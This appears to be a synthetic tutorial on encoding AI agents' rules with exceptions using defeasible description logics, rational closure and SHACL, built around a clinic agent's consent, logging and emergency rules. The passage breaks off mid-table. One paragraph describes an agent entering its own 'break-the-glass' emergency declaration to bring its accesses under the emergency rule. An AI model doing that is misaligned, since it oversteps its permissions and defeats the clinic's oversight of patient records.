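# Writing rules for AI agents with ontologies and defaults

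## Why rules with exceptions are written as knowledge bases

A knowledge base is a set of formal statements from which a program, called a reasoner, derives further statements. Its ontology is the part that defines classes of things and how they relate to one another. Biomedical researchers use knowledge bases heavily. For example, the large clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT can be expressed in an ontology language, and a reasoner can work out from its definitions which diseases are kinds of other diseases. Logicians and computer scientists have also used knowledge bases to represent rules of conduct, including rules for AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf. Rules of conduct nearly always have exceptions, and ordinary knowledge bases handle exceptions badly.

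Take a clinic whose AI agent opens patient records. The managers have written four rules for it:

- Consent rule: each access should have the patient's consent.
- Logging rule: the agent must log each access.
- Reporting rule: the agent must report any access without consent.
- Emergency rule: in an emergency the agent may proceed without consent.

Everyone at the clinic also intends the agent to log emergency accesses, but nobody wrote that down because the logging rule seems to cover it. Logging in an emergency is therefore an intended conclusion, which is a conclusion that the people who wrote the rules would say should follow in a given case. It is less clear whether the agent should report emergency accesses. A doctor might hold that an emergency access breaks no rule and needs no report, while a privacy officer might want a report of every access without consent, especially in emergencies.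 The English wording allows both readings, and the clinic may not notice until the doctor and the privacy officer disagree about a real case.

### Classes, relations and strict inclusions

Description logics are a family of logics for ontologies. Most are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can answer every question put to it in finite time, and the web standard OWL (Web Ontology Language) builds on them. A class, or concept, stands for a set of things, such as Access, Patient or EmergencyAccess. A relation, or role, links things in pairs, as *concerns* links an access to the patient whose record the agent opened. An individual is a single thing, such as access-17. A few operators build further classes from these names. ¬Consented is the class of everything without consent, EmergencyAccess ⊓ ¬Consented is the class of emergency accesses without consent, and ∃concerns.Minor is the class of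 things that concern at least one minor.

A strict inclusion, written C ⊑ D, means that every C is a D, without exception. If EmergencyAccess ⊑ Access and access-17 is an EmergencyAccess, the reasoner derives that access-17 is an Access. This step is valid because the knowledge base entails the conclusion, which means that the conclusion holds in every model of the knowledge base. A model is an interpretation in which all the statements in the knowledge base hold. An interpretation assigns a set of things to each class and a set of pairs to each relation.

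A description logic reasoner concludes only what is true in every model of the knowledge base, so it treats missing information differently from a database. Suppose the clinic has no entry on consent for access-17. A database query would normally treat the missing entry as a no. The reasoner concludes neither that consent exists nor that it is absent, because consent exists in some models and is absent in others. Logicians call this the open-world assumption.

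Entailment of this kind is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never removes a conclusion. A new statement can only rule out models, and whatever held in all the old models still holds in all the ones that remain. Mathematicians want this because proving a new theorem should not invalidate an earlier one. An exception, however, is information that should lead us to withdraw a conclusion.

### What a strict rule does to its exceptions

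Casini, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic*, give a compact example of the damage. Their knowledge base has three strict inclusions:

- Adult ⊑ Worker
- PhDStudent ⊑ Adult
- PhDStudent ⊑ ¬Worker

In any model, a PhD student would have to work because she is an adult, and not work because she is a PhD student. This is impossible, so no model contains a PhD student, and the reasoner derives PhDStudent ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ is the class with no members. The knowledge base is still consistent because it has models without PhD students, so an author who never checks for empty classes may miss the problem. If someone then adds the fact that Ben is a PhD student, the knowledge base has no model. A statement follows when it holds in every model, so every statement now follows, including that Ben works and that he does not.

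The clinic would have the same problem. If its managers write the consent rule as Access ⊑ Consented, the class of emergency accesses without consent is empty. The agent's access to an unconscious patient's record becomes logically impossible, although the managers meant to permit it as an exception. The reporting rule also has no effect, because it applies to accesses without consent and there can no longer be any.

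One fix is to write the exception into the rule, as in Adult ⊓ ¬PhDStudent ⊑ Worker. This works for one exception, but the author has to edit the rule again for each new one, such as retired people, prisoners or people on parental leave. The open-world assumption causes a worse problem. Under this assumption, a missing entry does not prove that something is false, so the reasoner must prove that Ana is not a PhD student, not retired, not a prisoner and so on before it can conclude that she works. The rule therefore yields no conclusion in ordinary cases with incomplete information, which are the cases its author most wanted it to cover.

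### Defaults and typicality

Casini and colleagues repair the example by replacing Adult ⊑ Worker with Adult ⊏~ Worker, a default, or defeasible inclusion, which means that typical adults are workers but some adults may not be. To give "typical" an exact meaning that a program can compute with, the logic assigns everything in an interpretation a height, a whole number from zero upwards, with lower things more typical than higher ones. The default C ⊏~ D holds when the lowest members of C are all in D, whether or not the higher members are.

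A world of two people shows how this works. Ana, at height 0, is an adult with a job. Ben, at height 1, is an adult and a PhD student without a job. The default about adults holds because Ana, the lowest adult, works, and Ben does not contradict it. Casini and colleagues then turn all three statements into defaults, to allow for PhD students who are very young and for those who have jobs. If we add Chloe, a PhD student with a job, at height 2, Ben is still the lowest PhD student, so "PhD students typically do not work" still holds.

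The heights also determine which default applies when two conflict. If typical adults work and typical PhD students do not, then no typical PhD student can be among the most typical adults, so every model must place the students higher. The more specific default, about students, therefore overrides the one about adults. This follows from the two defaults together, so nobody has to state the priority separately. *A strengthening of rational closure in DLs* (2016) expresses the same idea with an operator **T** that selects the typical instances of a class, so **T**(C) ⊑ D means that typical Cs are Ds, whereas C ⊑ D means that all Cs are.

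Checking what holds in every ranked model, the test used for strict inclusions, is too cautious for deciding what a set of defaults entails. Given only that adults typically work, this test does not let us conclude that red-haired adults typically work, because in some models red-haired adults are atypical for no stated reason. Most systems therefore presume typicality, treating everything as being as typical as the knowledge base allows. Rational closure is a standard way to compute the result. This presumption makes reasoning non-monotonic, because the reasoner concludes that red-haired adults typically work but withdraws the conclusion if someone adds a default to the contrary.

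### Where defaults came from

Raymond Reiter published default logic in 1980, before defaults were used in ontologies. In his logic, a default has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. For example, if x is an adult (the prerequisite), and the assumption that x works is consistent with everything else believed (the justification), the reasoner concludes that x works. The default does not apply to someone known to have no job, because the consistency check fails. Two defaults can also conflict. If "PhD students do not work" is also a default, both defaults apply to Ben, an adult PhD student, and the outcome depends on which one the reasoner applies first, because either one blocks the other. Reiter's logic accepts both outcomes as legitimate sets of belief, called extensions, and does not favour the more specific default unless the rule writer adds priorities.

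John McCarthy proposed a different approach, circumscription, also in 1980. In its best-known use, the rule writer states that every adult who is not abnormal works, and the reasoner considers only the models in which as few things as possible are abnormal. Its conclusions depend on these models rather than on the order of inference steps, and the same is true in later work on typicality.

In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) asked which principles any reasonable relation of "normally follows" should obey. One is cautious monotonicity, which says that learning something you already expected should not make you withdraw a conclusion. For example, if adults normally work, and adults normally pay tax, then adults who work normally pay tax. They proved that a short list of such principles exactly matches the reasoning produced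 by models ordered by preference, so an author who accepts the principles also gets such an ordering, and vice versa.

From about 2008, researchers applied these orderings to description logics, where they compare the individual things in a domain by typicality. *On Rational Closure in Description Logics of Typicality* (2013) distinguishes preferential models from rational ones. In preferential models the order need only be irreflexive and transitive. This means that nothing is more typical than itself, and if x is more typical than y and y than z, then x is more typical than z. Rational models add modularity, the condition that whenever x is more typical than y, any third thing z is less typical than x, more typical than y, or both. Modularity allows everything to be sorted into levels, which give the heights in the PhD-student example. *A framework for a modular multi-concept lexicographic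 closure semantics* (2020) calls such modular interpretations "ranked", which is now the more common word.

### What this offers for an AI agent

Knowledge bases appeal to people who write rules for agents partly because the conclusions are reproducible. The same knowledge base and question give the same answer on every run, and rewording the request doesn't change the answer once the formal facts are fixed. Conclusions can also be traced to particular statements, so when the clinic dislikes a result, someone can find the rule that produced it and change it.

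The most important safety benefit is probably that people can check conclusions in advance. The clinic's managers can ask whether typical emergency accesses are in the class Logged before the agent opens any records. Because the question is about classes rather than individual accesses, one answer covers every typical emergency access, including kinds that no one has imagined. Defaults do not make such questions much harder to answer in principle. The procedures that Casini and colleagues describe call an ordinary reasoner repeatedly, and they stay in the same complexity class as reasoning in the underlying logic without defaults.

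All of this concerns what follows from the rules. A knowledge base can entail that the agent must log an access, but the agent may still fail to log it because of how it was built. Some component must also decide from messages and sensor readings whether there is an emergency, a step called grounding. If it gets that fact wrong, conclusions correctly derived from the fact will still be wrong about the patient.

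### Defaults in plain English

The companies that build large AI models also write rules with exceptions, and they write them in prose. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) observes that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI's Model Spec is the best comparison because it uses "default" in something close to the logicians' sense. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its structure as of March 2026. Every policy and instruction has an authority level, and a "chain of command" determines which prevails in a conflict. A small set of hard rules binds both users and developers. The rest are defaults, which describe what the model should do when nobody has expressed a preference. Only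 an explicit instruction can override some defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity. Hints in the context may be enough to override others, such as tone.

OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. One such default, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), is that the model should approach questions objectively. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one by guessing what they would like to hear. A logician could write this with little loss as a default that answers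 are objective and a more specific default for answers to an explicit request for a viewpoint. The revision also, roughly speaking, turned a strict rule into a default. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which no user can override, to the user level.

Other parts of the Spec are hard to write as formulas. In the March account, the guidance on side effects is a list of considerations, such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions in proportion to the goal, which the model has to balance against finishing the task quickly. OpenAI describes rubrics like this one as helping in grey areas "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". One can write "the agent must log each access" as a formula, but a person or a model has to judge whether an action is proportionate before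 a reasoner can apply "keep actions proportionate".

A larger difference is what applies the rules. A model learns a prose specification through training, which is approximate. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a broadly similar document, which explains the reasons for its guidance and is used in training, and warns that the model's outputs might not always adhere to it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully match its Spec: training lags behind the text, sometimes accidentally teaches contrary behaviour, cannot cover every situation, and may produce the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new cases.

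OpenAI measures that gap with test prompts. In results released with the March post, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, though OpenAI cautioned that the prompts covered only text interactions and not yet agentic settings, where a model takes actions. Those models are now a generation old, so the method matters more than the figure. Testing can show that a model usually respects a default, but it reveals little about combinations of circumstances that the prompts leave out. A reasoner can determine what the rules imply for such a combination, but a knowledge base does not act, so it has no compliance rate. An agent in a clinic would need both behavioural tests and a reasoner's analysis of its rules.

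### A neglected literature, and the case for judgment

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, complain that "remarkably little" of the research on normative systems, the formal study of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, has carried over into AI alignment and safety. They say most current approaches either adjust the values inside a model, through fine-tuning or by steering its internal activations, or guide it with natural-language documents, and that these approaches lack a general theory of how rules regulate behaviour. The theory they sketch distinguishes norms from values. Given the relevant facts, conduct either complies with an applicable norm or violates it, and priorities can settle conflicts between norms. Values have to be weighed, because conduct can promote them to different degrees. This distinction helps explain why the logging rule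 is easier to write into a knowledge base than proportionality is.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about law in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They say alignment research has generally overlooked it, even though lawyers have long experience of applying general rules to unforeseen cases. Both complaints seem fair as descriptions of the field, but they do not show that models trained by companies would behave better if their developers had started from formal norms. Sileno and Zurek, who offer a conceptual architecture and no experiment, do not claim that they would.

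The obvious reply is that written instructions don't cover every case. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the post that announced the October revision, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The Spec itself, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users "did not fully anticipate". Sileno and Zurek agree that hard constraints may be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date, and that hard cases again call for judgment. Kolt and colleagues expect that laws and safety specifications will inevitably leave gaps.

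Relying on judgment is also risky, as the same passage of the Spec notes, because a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its own judgment in place of that person's. It is also unclear how well a prose document teaches judgment. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers and so give little help with difficult cases. OpenAI holds that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models grow more capable, and defends explicit policies by arguing that they make behaviour more predictable. The two sides disagree less than the complaint and the reply suggest, since both want some explicit rules and some judgment. They differ over how much of the explicit part should be in a form that a reasoner can process.

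Suppose a patient refuses in writing to let the clinic's agent open her record, and months later she is brought in unconscious. The emergency rule, as written, permits the agent to open it. A knowledge base built from the four rules would give that answer every time and identify the rule behind it, and anyone could have queried it about such a case months earlier. But the managers never decided whether her refusal should outweigh the emergency, and no reasoner can derive that from the rules they wrote.

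## Choosing the classes the rules speak about

The case of the patient who refused in writing shows a gap in both the clinic's rules and its vocabulary. The class ¬Consented includes accesses that a patient has refused and accesses that nobody asked her about. Rules can only distinguish cases that the vocabulary distinguishes, so the managers cannot write a rule for refusals alone until they add a class such as Refused.

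Authors of a knowledge base therefore start by deciding which agents, actions, resources and circumstances get a class. A workable test is whether some rule treats the members differently from everything else. The clinic's rules never mention the day of the week, so weekend accesses need no class. They do mention emergencies, consent, logging and reporting, which suggests this vocabulary:

- Access: every opening of a patient's record
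- EmergencyAccess ⊑ Access: the accesses that happen in an emergency
- Consented: the accesses to which the patient has consented
- Logged: the accesses that have an entry in the clinic's log
- Reported: the accesses that the agent has reported to the privacy officer

Patients, records and agents each have their own class. The relation *concerns* links each access to the patient, *opens* links it to the record, and *performedBy* links it to the agent that opened the record. The logging rule becomes the default Access ⊏~ Logged, which means that typical accesses have a log entry. This formula describes accesses but does not yet express the agent's duty to log them.

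### Why an access is a thing with properties

If each access is an individual, the author can record that the patient consented to Monday's access but not to Tuesday's, by putting only Monday's in Consented. A single relation, *opened*, between the agent and the record would be simpler, but it can't distinguish the two accesses. A relation in a description logic is a set of pairs, and the agent and the record form the same pair however often the agent opens the record.

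Logicians call this reification. Robaldo and Pozzato's *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* traces it to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who introduced it in 1967 for a narrow range of entities, and to Jerry Hobbs, who extended it to practically everything a sentence can describe. Instead of writing leave(John), Hobbs adds an individual that stands for the fact that John leaves, so that further statements can describe that individual. Robaldo and Pozzato need this for rules about how someone does something. Suppose a driver must pay £3 at a parking meter that takes only cash. A program can work out that the driver must pay in cash if the payment is represented as an individual with an instrument, but not if "pays" is a single indivisible symbol.

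Consent needs the same treatment. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes the IEEE 7007 standard, in which consent is a three-place relation, as when John consents to share his medical record with Hospital X for its admission process. OWL has only two-place relations, so an OWL author would make the consent an individual, with links to the person, the data and the recipient.

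Attaching consent to the patient instead of the access is simpler, but it can give wrong answers. *Bridging Ethics and Law in AI Systems with a Structured Rule Language* (2025) presents a small language in which ethicists and lawyers can write rules, and a compiler that turns them into OWL and SWRL, an extension of OWL with if–then rules. Its test case is a medical system that requests patient data, much like the clinic's agent. In that system, consent is a true-or-false value attached to the patient, so a patient who has agreed that her surgeon may read her record would count as having agreed to a request from the billing office. The paper's first model also attached the emergency to the patient, which would allow the billing office's request whenever she was in danger. The case study attaches the emergency to the request instead, which is safer. The clinic's Consented is a class of accesses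 for the same reason, although someone must then work out which accesses a given consent form covers.

### How one prohibition covers many kinds of data

Suppose the clinic forbids its agent to send health information to outsiders. The author attaches the prohibition to a class HealthInformation, with Prescription, TestResult and MedicalImage as subclasses. The reasoner derives that every prescription is health information, so the prohibition covers prescriptions. If the clinic later stores genomic data, someone adds GenomicData ⊑ TestResult, and the prohibition covers genomic data too, with no change to the rule. A list of forbidden file types would leave the new data unprotected until someone remembered to extend the list.

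Such additions are frequent. The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) is a public catalogue of terms for describing how organisations handle personal data. According to W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.3* (2026), one release added 112 terms to its health-sector extension, including genomic data, medical imaging and discharge reports. An author with a separate rule for each kind of data would have had to consider all 112.

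Inheritance also magnifies mistakes. If someone puts the clinic's opening hours under HealthInformation, the agent may no longer tell a caller when the clinic opens. The reasoner cannot detect the mistake, because the conclusion follows correctly from a false statement.

### What counts as an emergency

The four rules do not tell a program which accesses are emergency accesses. That takes a different kind of statement, one that gives something a status: X counts as Y in a certain setting. The philosopher John Searle used this formula to explain institutional facts, such as a printed piece of paper counting as money. The clinic might state that opening the record of an unconscious patient counts as an emergency access:

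Access ⊓ ∃concerns.Unconscious ⊑ EmergencyAccess

This statement doesn't require or permit anything by itself, but it determines which cases the emergency rule covers. People who agree on a rule can therefore still disagree about how it applies. In the standard example, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, everyone may accept a rule that forbids vehicles in a park and still argue about whether it covers bicycles and roller skates. Similarly, the clinic's doctor and privacy officer may both support the emergency rule but disagree about whether it covers a patient who is awake but confused. Editing the counts-as statement changes what the agent may do without changing the rule itself, so a reviewer who reads only the rules can miss the change.

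The clinic's statement is too broad, because it also covers patients who are unconscious under general anaesthetic for a planned operation. The managers could turn it into a default and add a more specific default for planned operations. The statement is also incomplete, because it gives one sufficient condition for an emergency, so the reasoner can never use it to conclude that an access is *not* an emergency access. Replacing ⊑ with ≡, which makes the two classes identical, would allow that conclusion but would exclude a stroke patient who is still awake.

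Another option is to treat a case as an emergency when someone has declared it one. Some hospital systems have a "break-the-glass" function that lets a doctor override the access controls by declaring an emergency. A program can easily check whether a declaration exists, but doctors can make one wrongly or forget to make one. An AI agent that can enter the declaration itself can also bring its own accesses under the emergency rule, and the reasoner will correctly conclude that each one is permitted.

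*Bridging Ethics and Law in AI Systems with a Structured Rule Language* avoids the problem in its case study by treating "emergency" as a true-or-false value, which its authors set for each of three scenarios. This is a fair way to test the rules, but it leaves open who would set the value in a hospital and by what criteria.

### One record with an empty consent field

Suppose the consent field for access-17 is empty. Under the open-world assumption, an OWL reasoner treats consent as unknown, so a rule about accesses without consent does not apply to access-17. Making the field compulsory in OWL doesn't help. If the ontology states that every access has a consent form, the reasoner infers that access-17 has an unnamed form instead of reporting that the form is missing.

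SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, does check for the form. It validates data in RDF, a web format that stores information as statements of subject, relation and object. An author writes a "shape", which is a set of constraints on some of the data, and usually names a class as its target. As W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) explains, a processor then checks every instance of that class against the constraints. One constraint sets a minimum number of values for a property. If the minimum for consent is one, the processor counts the values for access-17, finds none and reports a violation. This is a closed-world check, because a value missing from the data counts as absent.

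| Consent field of access-17 | What the OWL reasoner concludes | SHACL check for at least one value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | It is in Consented | Passes |
| No | It is in ¬Consented | Passes |
| Empty | Nothing about consent | Fails |

A recorded "no" passes because the check tests only whether the record is complete, not whether the access was allowed. A failed check doesn't prove that the patient withheld consent, since a nurse may have forgotten the form. The clinic still has to decide what should happen when the field is empty.

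If an agent has no record of a patient's consent, it should usually assume that she has not given it. *Bridging Ethics and Law in AI Systems with a Structured Rule Language* makes the same point and suggests stating negative facts explicitly as a workaround. One of its rules flags a violation when consent is stated as "false", and another recognises a compliant request when consent is stated as "true", so a request with an empty consent field would be neither. But treating every missing fact as false would be dangerous, because the agent would then conclude that a patient with an empty allergy field has no allergies.

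A clinic could use both tools, running the reasoner first so that validation covers the labels it adds. SHACL follows subclass statements, so a shape for Access also checks anything labelled EmergencyAccess, but W3C does not require processors to draw further inferences. If access-17 is an emergency access only because of the counts-as statement, a shape for EmergencyAccess may not be applied to it unless a reasoner has added the label first. Authors can declare which inferences a shape depends on, and a processor that doesn't support them must signal a failure. SHACL 1.2 was still a working draft in August 2026, and the latest finished standard, which W3C calls a Recommendation, dates from 2017.

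### Vocabularies that already exist

The clinic can take some of its classes from a published standard. In November 2021 IEEE, the engineering association, published standard 7007 for "ethically driven" robots and automation systems, which it lists as active (IEEE, 2021). The standard contains five ontologies. One defines general concepts such as agent, process and plan, and the others cover norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency, and the handling of violations. The ontology for violations would be useful to the clinic because it has classes for a violation, the monitor that detects it, and the process of assigning responsibility. A follow-on project, P7007.1, is meant to add classes for the risks of AI systems, including software that doesn't control a robot.

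Houghtaling and colleagues, who helped write the standard, point out that it provides terms for norms without prescribing any particular norms. However, its axioms do build in some positions, including that an autonomous system acting alone cannot be held responsible for a violation, on the grounds that such systems lack legal personality and moral agency. Many lawyers would agree, but a clinic should know that adopting the axioms means adopting this view. The standard also uses a first-order logic that is more expressive than OWL, so translating it into OWL keeps the terms but loses some of the axioms and some of the conclusions that depend on them.

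The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) covers policies about using digital content and services. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, describes ODRL's model as a way to express permissions, prohibitions and obligations over digital assets. A clinic could use it to state that a research partner may analyse a dataset but must delete it afterwards. ODRL has been a W3C Recommendation since 2018, and W3C's *Upcoming*, an announcement of a workshop on ODRL's future, reports growing use in finance, digital media and data sharing.

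ODRL lacks a formal semantics, so two programs can read the same policy and reach different conclusions about whether it allows an action. For this reason, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, cite ODRL as a case where engineering has run ahead of science. Iannella (2026), co-chair of the ODRL community group, calls the existing model "sound and robust" in the talk *A Future Path for ODRL*, but asks for an accompanying semantic model, more OWL axioms, and SHACL validation. The proposed working group would run from January 2027 to December 2028, so for now an author who needs exact conclusions has to supply the semantics.

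The Data Privacy Vocabulary is the closest match for the clinic's data. Pandit, Esteves and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV)* as a machine-readable vocabulary for the processing of personal data, with extensions for particular laws. Version 2.3, from February 2026, has 9,982 concepts, including 1,175 in the core, but more than half of the total are place names. It now includes AIAgent, and extensions cover the EU's data protection law and AI Act. The health-sector terms are still a draft. A W3C community group produces the vocabulary, but W3C (2024) states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. According to an agenda by Pandit (2026), the group was finalising version 2.4 in June for release in July.

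Robaldo and Pozzato instead address what to record when rules conflict. They define a conflict as two norms that both hold, where complying with one means violating the other. For example, if a building is on fire during a sandstorm, people may have a duty to leave and a duty to stay. Most logics of obligation derive a contradiction from this, which Robaldo and Pozzato reject because the situation can occur. Their ontology represents conflicts and violations explicitly, so that a program can find them and notify whoever maintains the rules. It is research software with public code rather than a standard.

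The clinic's unconscious patient fits one of their categories, the "unilateral" conflict. Suppose her written refusal prohibits the agent from opening her record while the emergency rule permits it, and nobody has said which prevails. The conflict is unilateral because the agent violates the prohibition if it opens the record but violates nothing if it leaves the record closed. An ontology that can represent this would let the managers search for such cases before a patient arrives. They would still have to decide which rule should win and, with any of these vocabularies, whether a confused patient counts as an emergency.

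### How a vocabulary fails

The easiest mistake to miss is failing to give a resource a specific class. A receptionist scans a letter from a specialist, and the system files it as Document. Nobody has recorded that the letter is health information, so the reasoner cannot infer that the rule against sending it applies. If the agent does whatever the rules don't forbid, it may send the letter out. Under default deny, where the agent refuses whatever the rules don't expressly permit, the letter stays in the clinic, but the agent may also withhold an unclassified document that a surgeon urgently needs. A SHACL shape that requires every document to have a more specific class would catch the omission earlier.

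A class can also be too wide. IEEE 7007 treats any digital file that encodes information about someone as personal data. That may suit a general standard, but suppose the clinic borrows the class and requires consent before its agent opens any personal data. The clinic's log records whose files the agent has opened, so the log is also personal data. The agent would then need consent from the patients named in the log before opening it to add an entry, and the consent rule would obstruct the logging rule. The clinic didn't intend this result, but it follows correctly from the definition and the consent rule.

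Problems also arise when two teams use the same name for different things. The clinic's lawyers use "agent" to mean a person with authority to act for a patient, and they write a rule that a patient's agent may open her record. The software team uses Agent for programs and records the AI system as each patient's assigned agent. Once the two files share a class and a relation, the reasoner concludes that the AI system may open every patient's record. The combined knowledge base is consistent, so the reasoner reports no error. The Data Privacy Vocabulary's maintainers addressed a similar ambiguity in version 2.3 by adding separate classes, LegalAgent and SoftwareAgent.

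The same release shows that a name can change meaning within a single vocabulary. ServiceProvision, a purpose for which an organisation may use data, used to include a range of service-related purposes. Version 2.3 moved several of them to a new, broader class called ServiceManagement. W3C flags the change and advises users to check whether they need the added terms. If a clinic updates without checking, its permissions and prohibitions for ServiceProvision could cover less than before.

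## Working out what the defaults entail

With classes for accesses, emergencies, consent and logging, the clinic's managers can write down part of their rules as one strict inclusion and three defaults:

- EmergencyAccess ⊑ Access
- Access ⊏~ Consented
- Access ⊏~ Logged
- EmergencyAccess ⊏~ ¬Consented

The last line records only that emergency patients have typically not consented. The emergency rule, which permits the agent to go ahead, is a separate statement. The managers would expect these four statements to imply that emergency accesses have a log entry, since none of them gives a reason to doubt it. Rational closure, the standard way to compute what follows from defaults, does not yield that conclusion because of how it determines which defaults still apply to an exception.

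### Heights and typical members

Ranked interpretations place more typical things lower, and they work for accesses as they did for Ana and Ben. *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (Meyer, Moodley and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory for ALC, a description logic with "and", "or", "not" and statements about what a thing is related to. The heights have no gaps, so if something is at height 2, there are also things at heights 1 and 0. A class has the height of its lowest members, and an empty class has infinite height.

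If a class has members, one can test a default about it by comparing two heights. Access ⊏~ Logged holds when Access ⊓ Logged is lower than Access ⊓ ¬Logged. Heights can also test strict inclusions. EmergencyAccess ⊑ Access holds when the class of emergency accesses that are not accesses is empty and therefore has infinite height.

Heights represent expectations, not frequencies. Meyer and colleagues follow the logician Craig Boutilier, who held that nothing is normal in itself and that an ordering encodes what someone expects. Even if most accesses in a trauma unit are emergency accesses, the clinic's defaults would still place emergency accesses above ordinary ones, because they go against an expectation about accesses in general.

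The typicality operator **T**, which turns Access ⊏~ Logged into **T**(Access) ⊑ Logged, can also express statements that a default cannot. *Defeasible Reasoning in SROEL* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2018) allows **T** on the right of an inclusion, for example to state that all of Mary's friends are typical students. If typical students are young, then every friend of Mary's is young. A clinic could similarly state that every access for a routine appointment is a typical access, but then a single routine access without a log entry would contradict the knowledge base.

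### The postulates

The principles that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor proposed in 1990, now known as the KLM postulates, tell anyone who accepts some defaults which others to accept as well. Six of them characterise preferential reasoning:

| Postulate | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Typical Cs are Cs | Typical accesses are accesses |
| Left logical equivalence | Classes that must have the same members have the same defaults | If UrgentAccess is another name for EmergencyAccess, typical urgent accesses also lack consent |
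| Right weakening | If typical Cs are Ds and all Ds are Es, typical Cs are Es | Typical accesses have a log entry and every log entry has a time, so typical accesses have a recorded time |
| And | If typical Cs are Ds and typical Cs are Es, typical Cs are both | Typical accesses have both consent and a log entry |
| Or | If typical Cs are Es and typical Ds are Es, typical members of the two classes combined are Es | If typical accesses for nurses and typical accesses for doctors have a log entry, so do typical accesses for either |
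| Cautious monotonicity | If typical Cs are both Ds and Es, typical Cs that are Ds are Es | Typical accesses with consent have a log entry |

The And rule is another reason a default cannot mean "at least 95 per cent". If 95 per cent of accesses have consent and 95 per cent have a log entry, as few as 90 per cent may have both.

Meyer and colleagues prove that, in ALC, a set of defaults describes some preferential interpretation exactly when it satisfies these postulates and a condition that rules out an empty world. The original propositional logic had no relations, yet the proof needs no extra postulates about them, which they find perhaps surprising.

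A seventh postulate, rational monotonicity, also corresponds exactly to orderings that sort everything into levels. Under this postulate, if typical Cs are Ds, then typical Cs that are also Es are Ds, unless typical Cs are *not* Es. For example, typical accesses have a log entry, and nothing in the clinic's statements implies that typical accesses do not happen at night, so typical night-time accesses should have one too.

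The "unless" clause applies to emergency accesses. Typical accesses have consent and typical emergency accesses don't, so typical accesses are not emergency accesses. We therefore can't use rational monotonicity to infer whether emergency accesses have a log entry, and the other postulates don't determine this either.

### The presumption of typicality

Rational monotonicity holds in every ranked interpretation, but it can fail for the set of conclusions that all ranked models share. As with the red-haired adults, some models, but not others, make every night-time access atypical for no stated reason and leave it without a log entry. So neither "typical night-time accesses have a log entry" nor "typical accesses happen by day" holds in every model. Meyer and colleagues prove that considering only ranked models adds no conclusions to those that hold in every preferential model.

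To draw more conclusions, a reasoner needs the presumption of typicality, which favours the models with the lowest heights. In *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic*, Booth, Casini and colleagues (2018) describe how this works for propositional logic, where whole situations are ordered. They compare two ranked models level by level from the bottom and, at the first level where the models differ, prefer the one that has all of the other's situations at that level and more. Any satisfiable set of defaults has exactly one most preferred model, and the defaults that hold in it form the rational closure.

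For description logics, Meyer and colleagues build a comparable model by placing all the ranked models over a fixed infinite domain side by side, with each object keeping its height. A class at height 0 in any of these models is also at height 0 in the combined one.

### The rational closure algorithm

No program can construct that infinite model, but it doesn't have to. The algorithm that Meyer and colleagues give finds the same conclusions by asking an ordinary reasoner a series of questions about strict statements:

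1. Turn each default C ⊏~ D into its strict counterpart, the class ¬C ⊔ D of things that either are not Cs or are Ds. Something that belongs to all of these classes obeys every default.
2. For each default, ask the reasoner whether a member of C could obey all the defaults at once, given the strict inclusions. If not, C is an exceptional class and the default is exceptional too.
3. Give rank 0 to the defaults that are not exceptional and set them aside. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with the remaining defaults to find those of rank 1, then rank 2, and so on.
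4. If a pass removes nothing and some defaults remain, those defaults have infinite rank, and their classes cannot have members. Replace them with strict inclusions and start again from step 1, because the new inclusions may make other classes exceptional.
5. To find out whether C ⊏~ D follows, begin with all the defaults. If no member of C could obey them all, drop those of rank 0, then those of rank 1, until a member of C could obey everything that remains. Then ask whether every C that obeys the remaining defaults is a D. If no defaults remain, use the strict inclusions alone.

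The rank of a class is the number of levels the program has to drop in step 5. A class of rank 1 therefore loses all the defaults of rank 0 and keeps those of rank 1 and above.

### Running it on the clinic's rules

The first pass tests the class on the left of each of the three defaults. An access can obey all three if it has consent and a log entry and is not an emergency access. Access is therefore not exceptional, and Access ⊏~ Consented and Access ⊏~ Logged get rank 0. EmergencyAccess is exceptional because an emergency access is also an access, so it would need both to have consent and to lack it to obey all three defaults.

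The second pass has only one default left, EmergencyAccess ⊏~ ¬Consented. An emergency access can obey it by lacking consent, so the default and its class have rank 1. Nothing remains after that, and step 4 changes nothing. The managers can now ask their questions:

| Does it follow that... | Defaults used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
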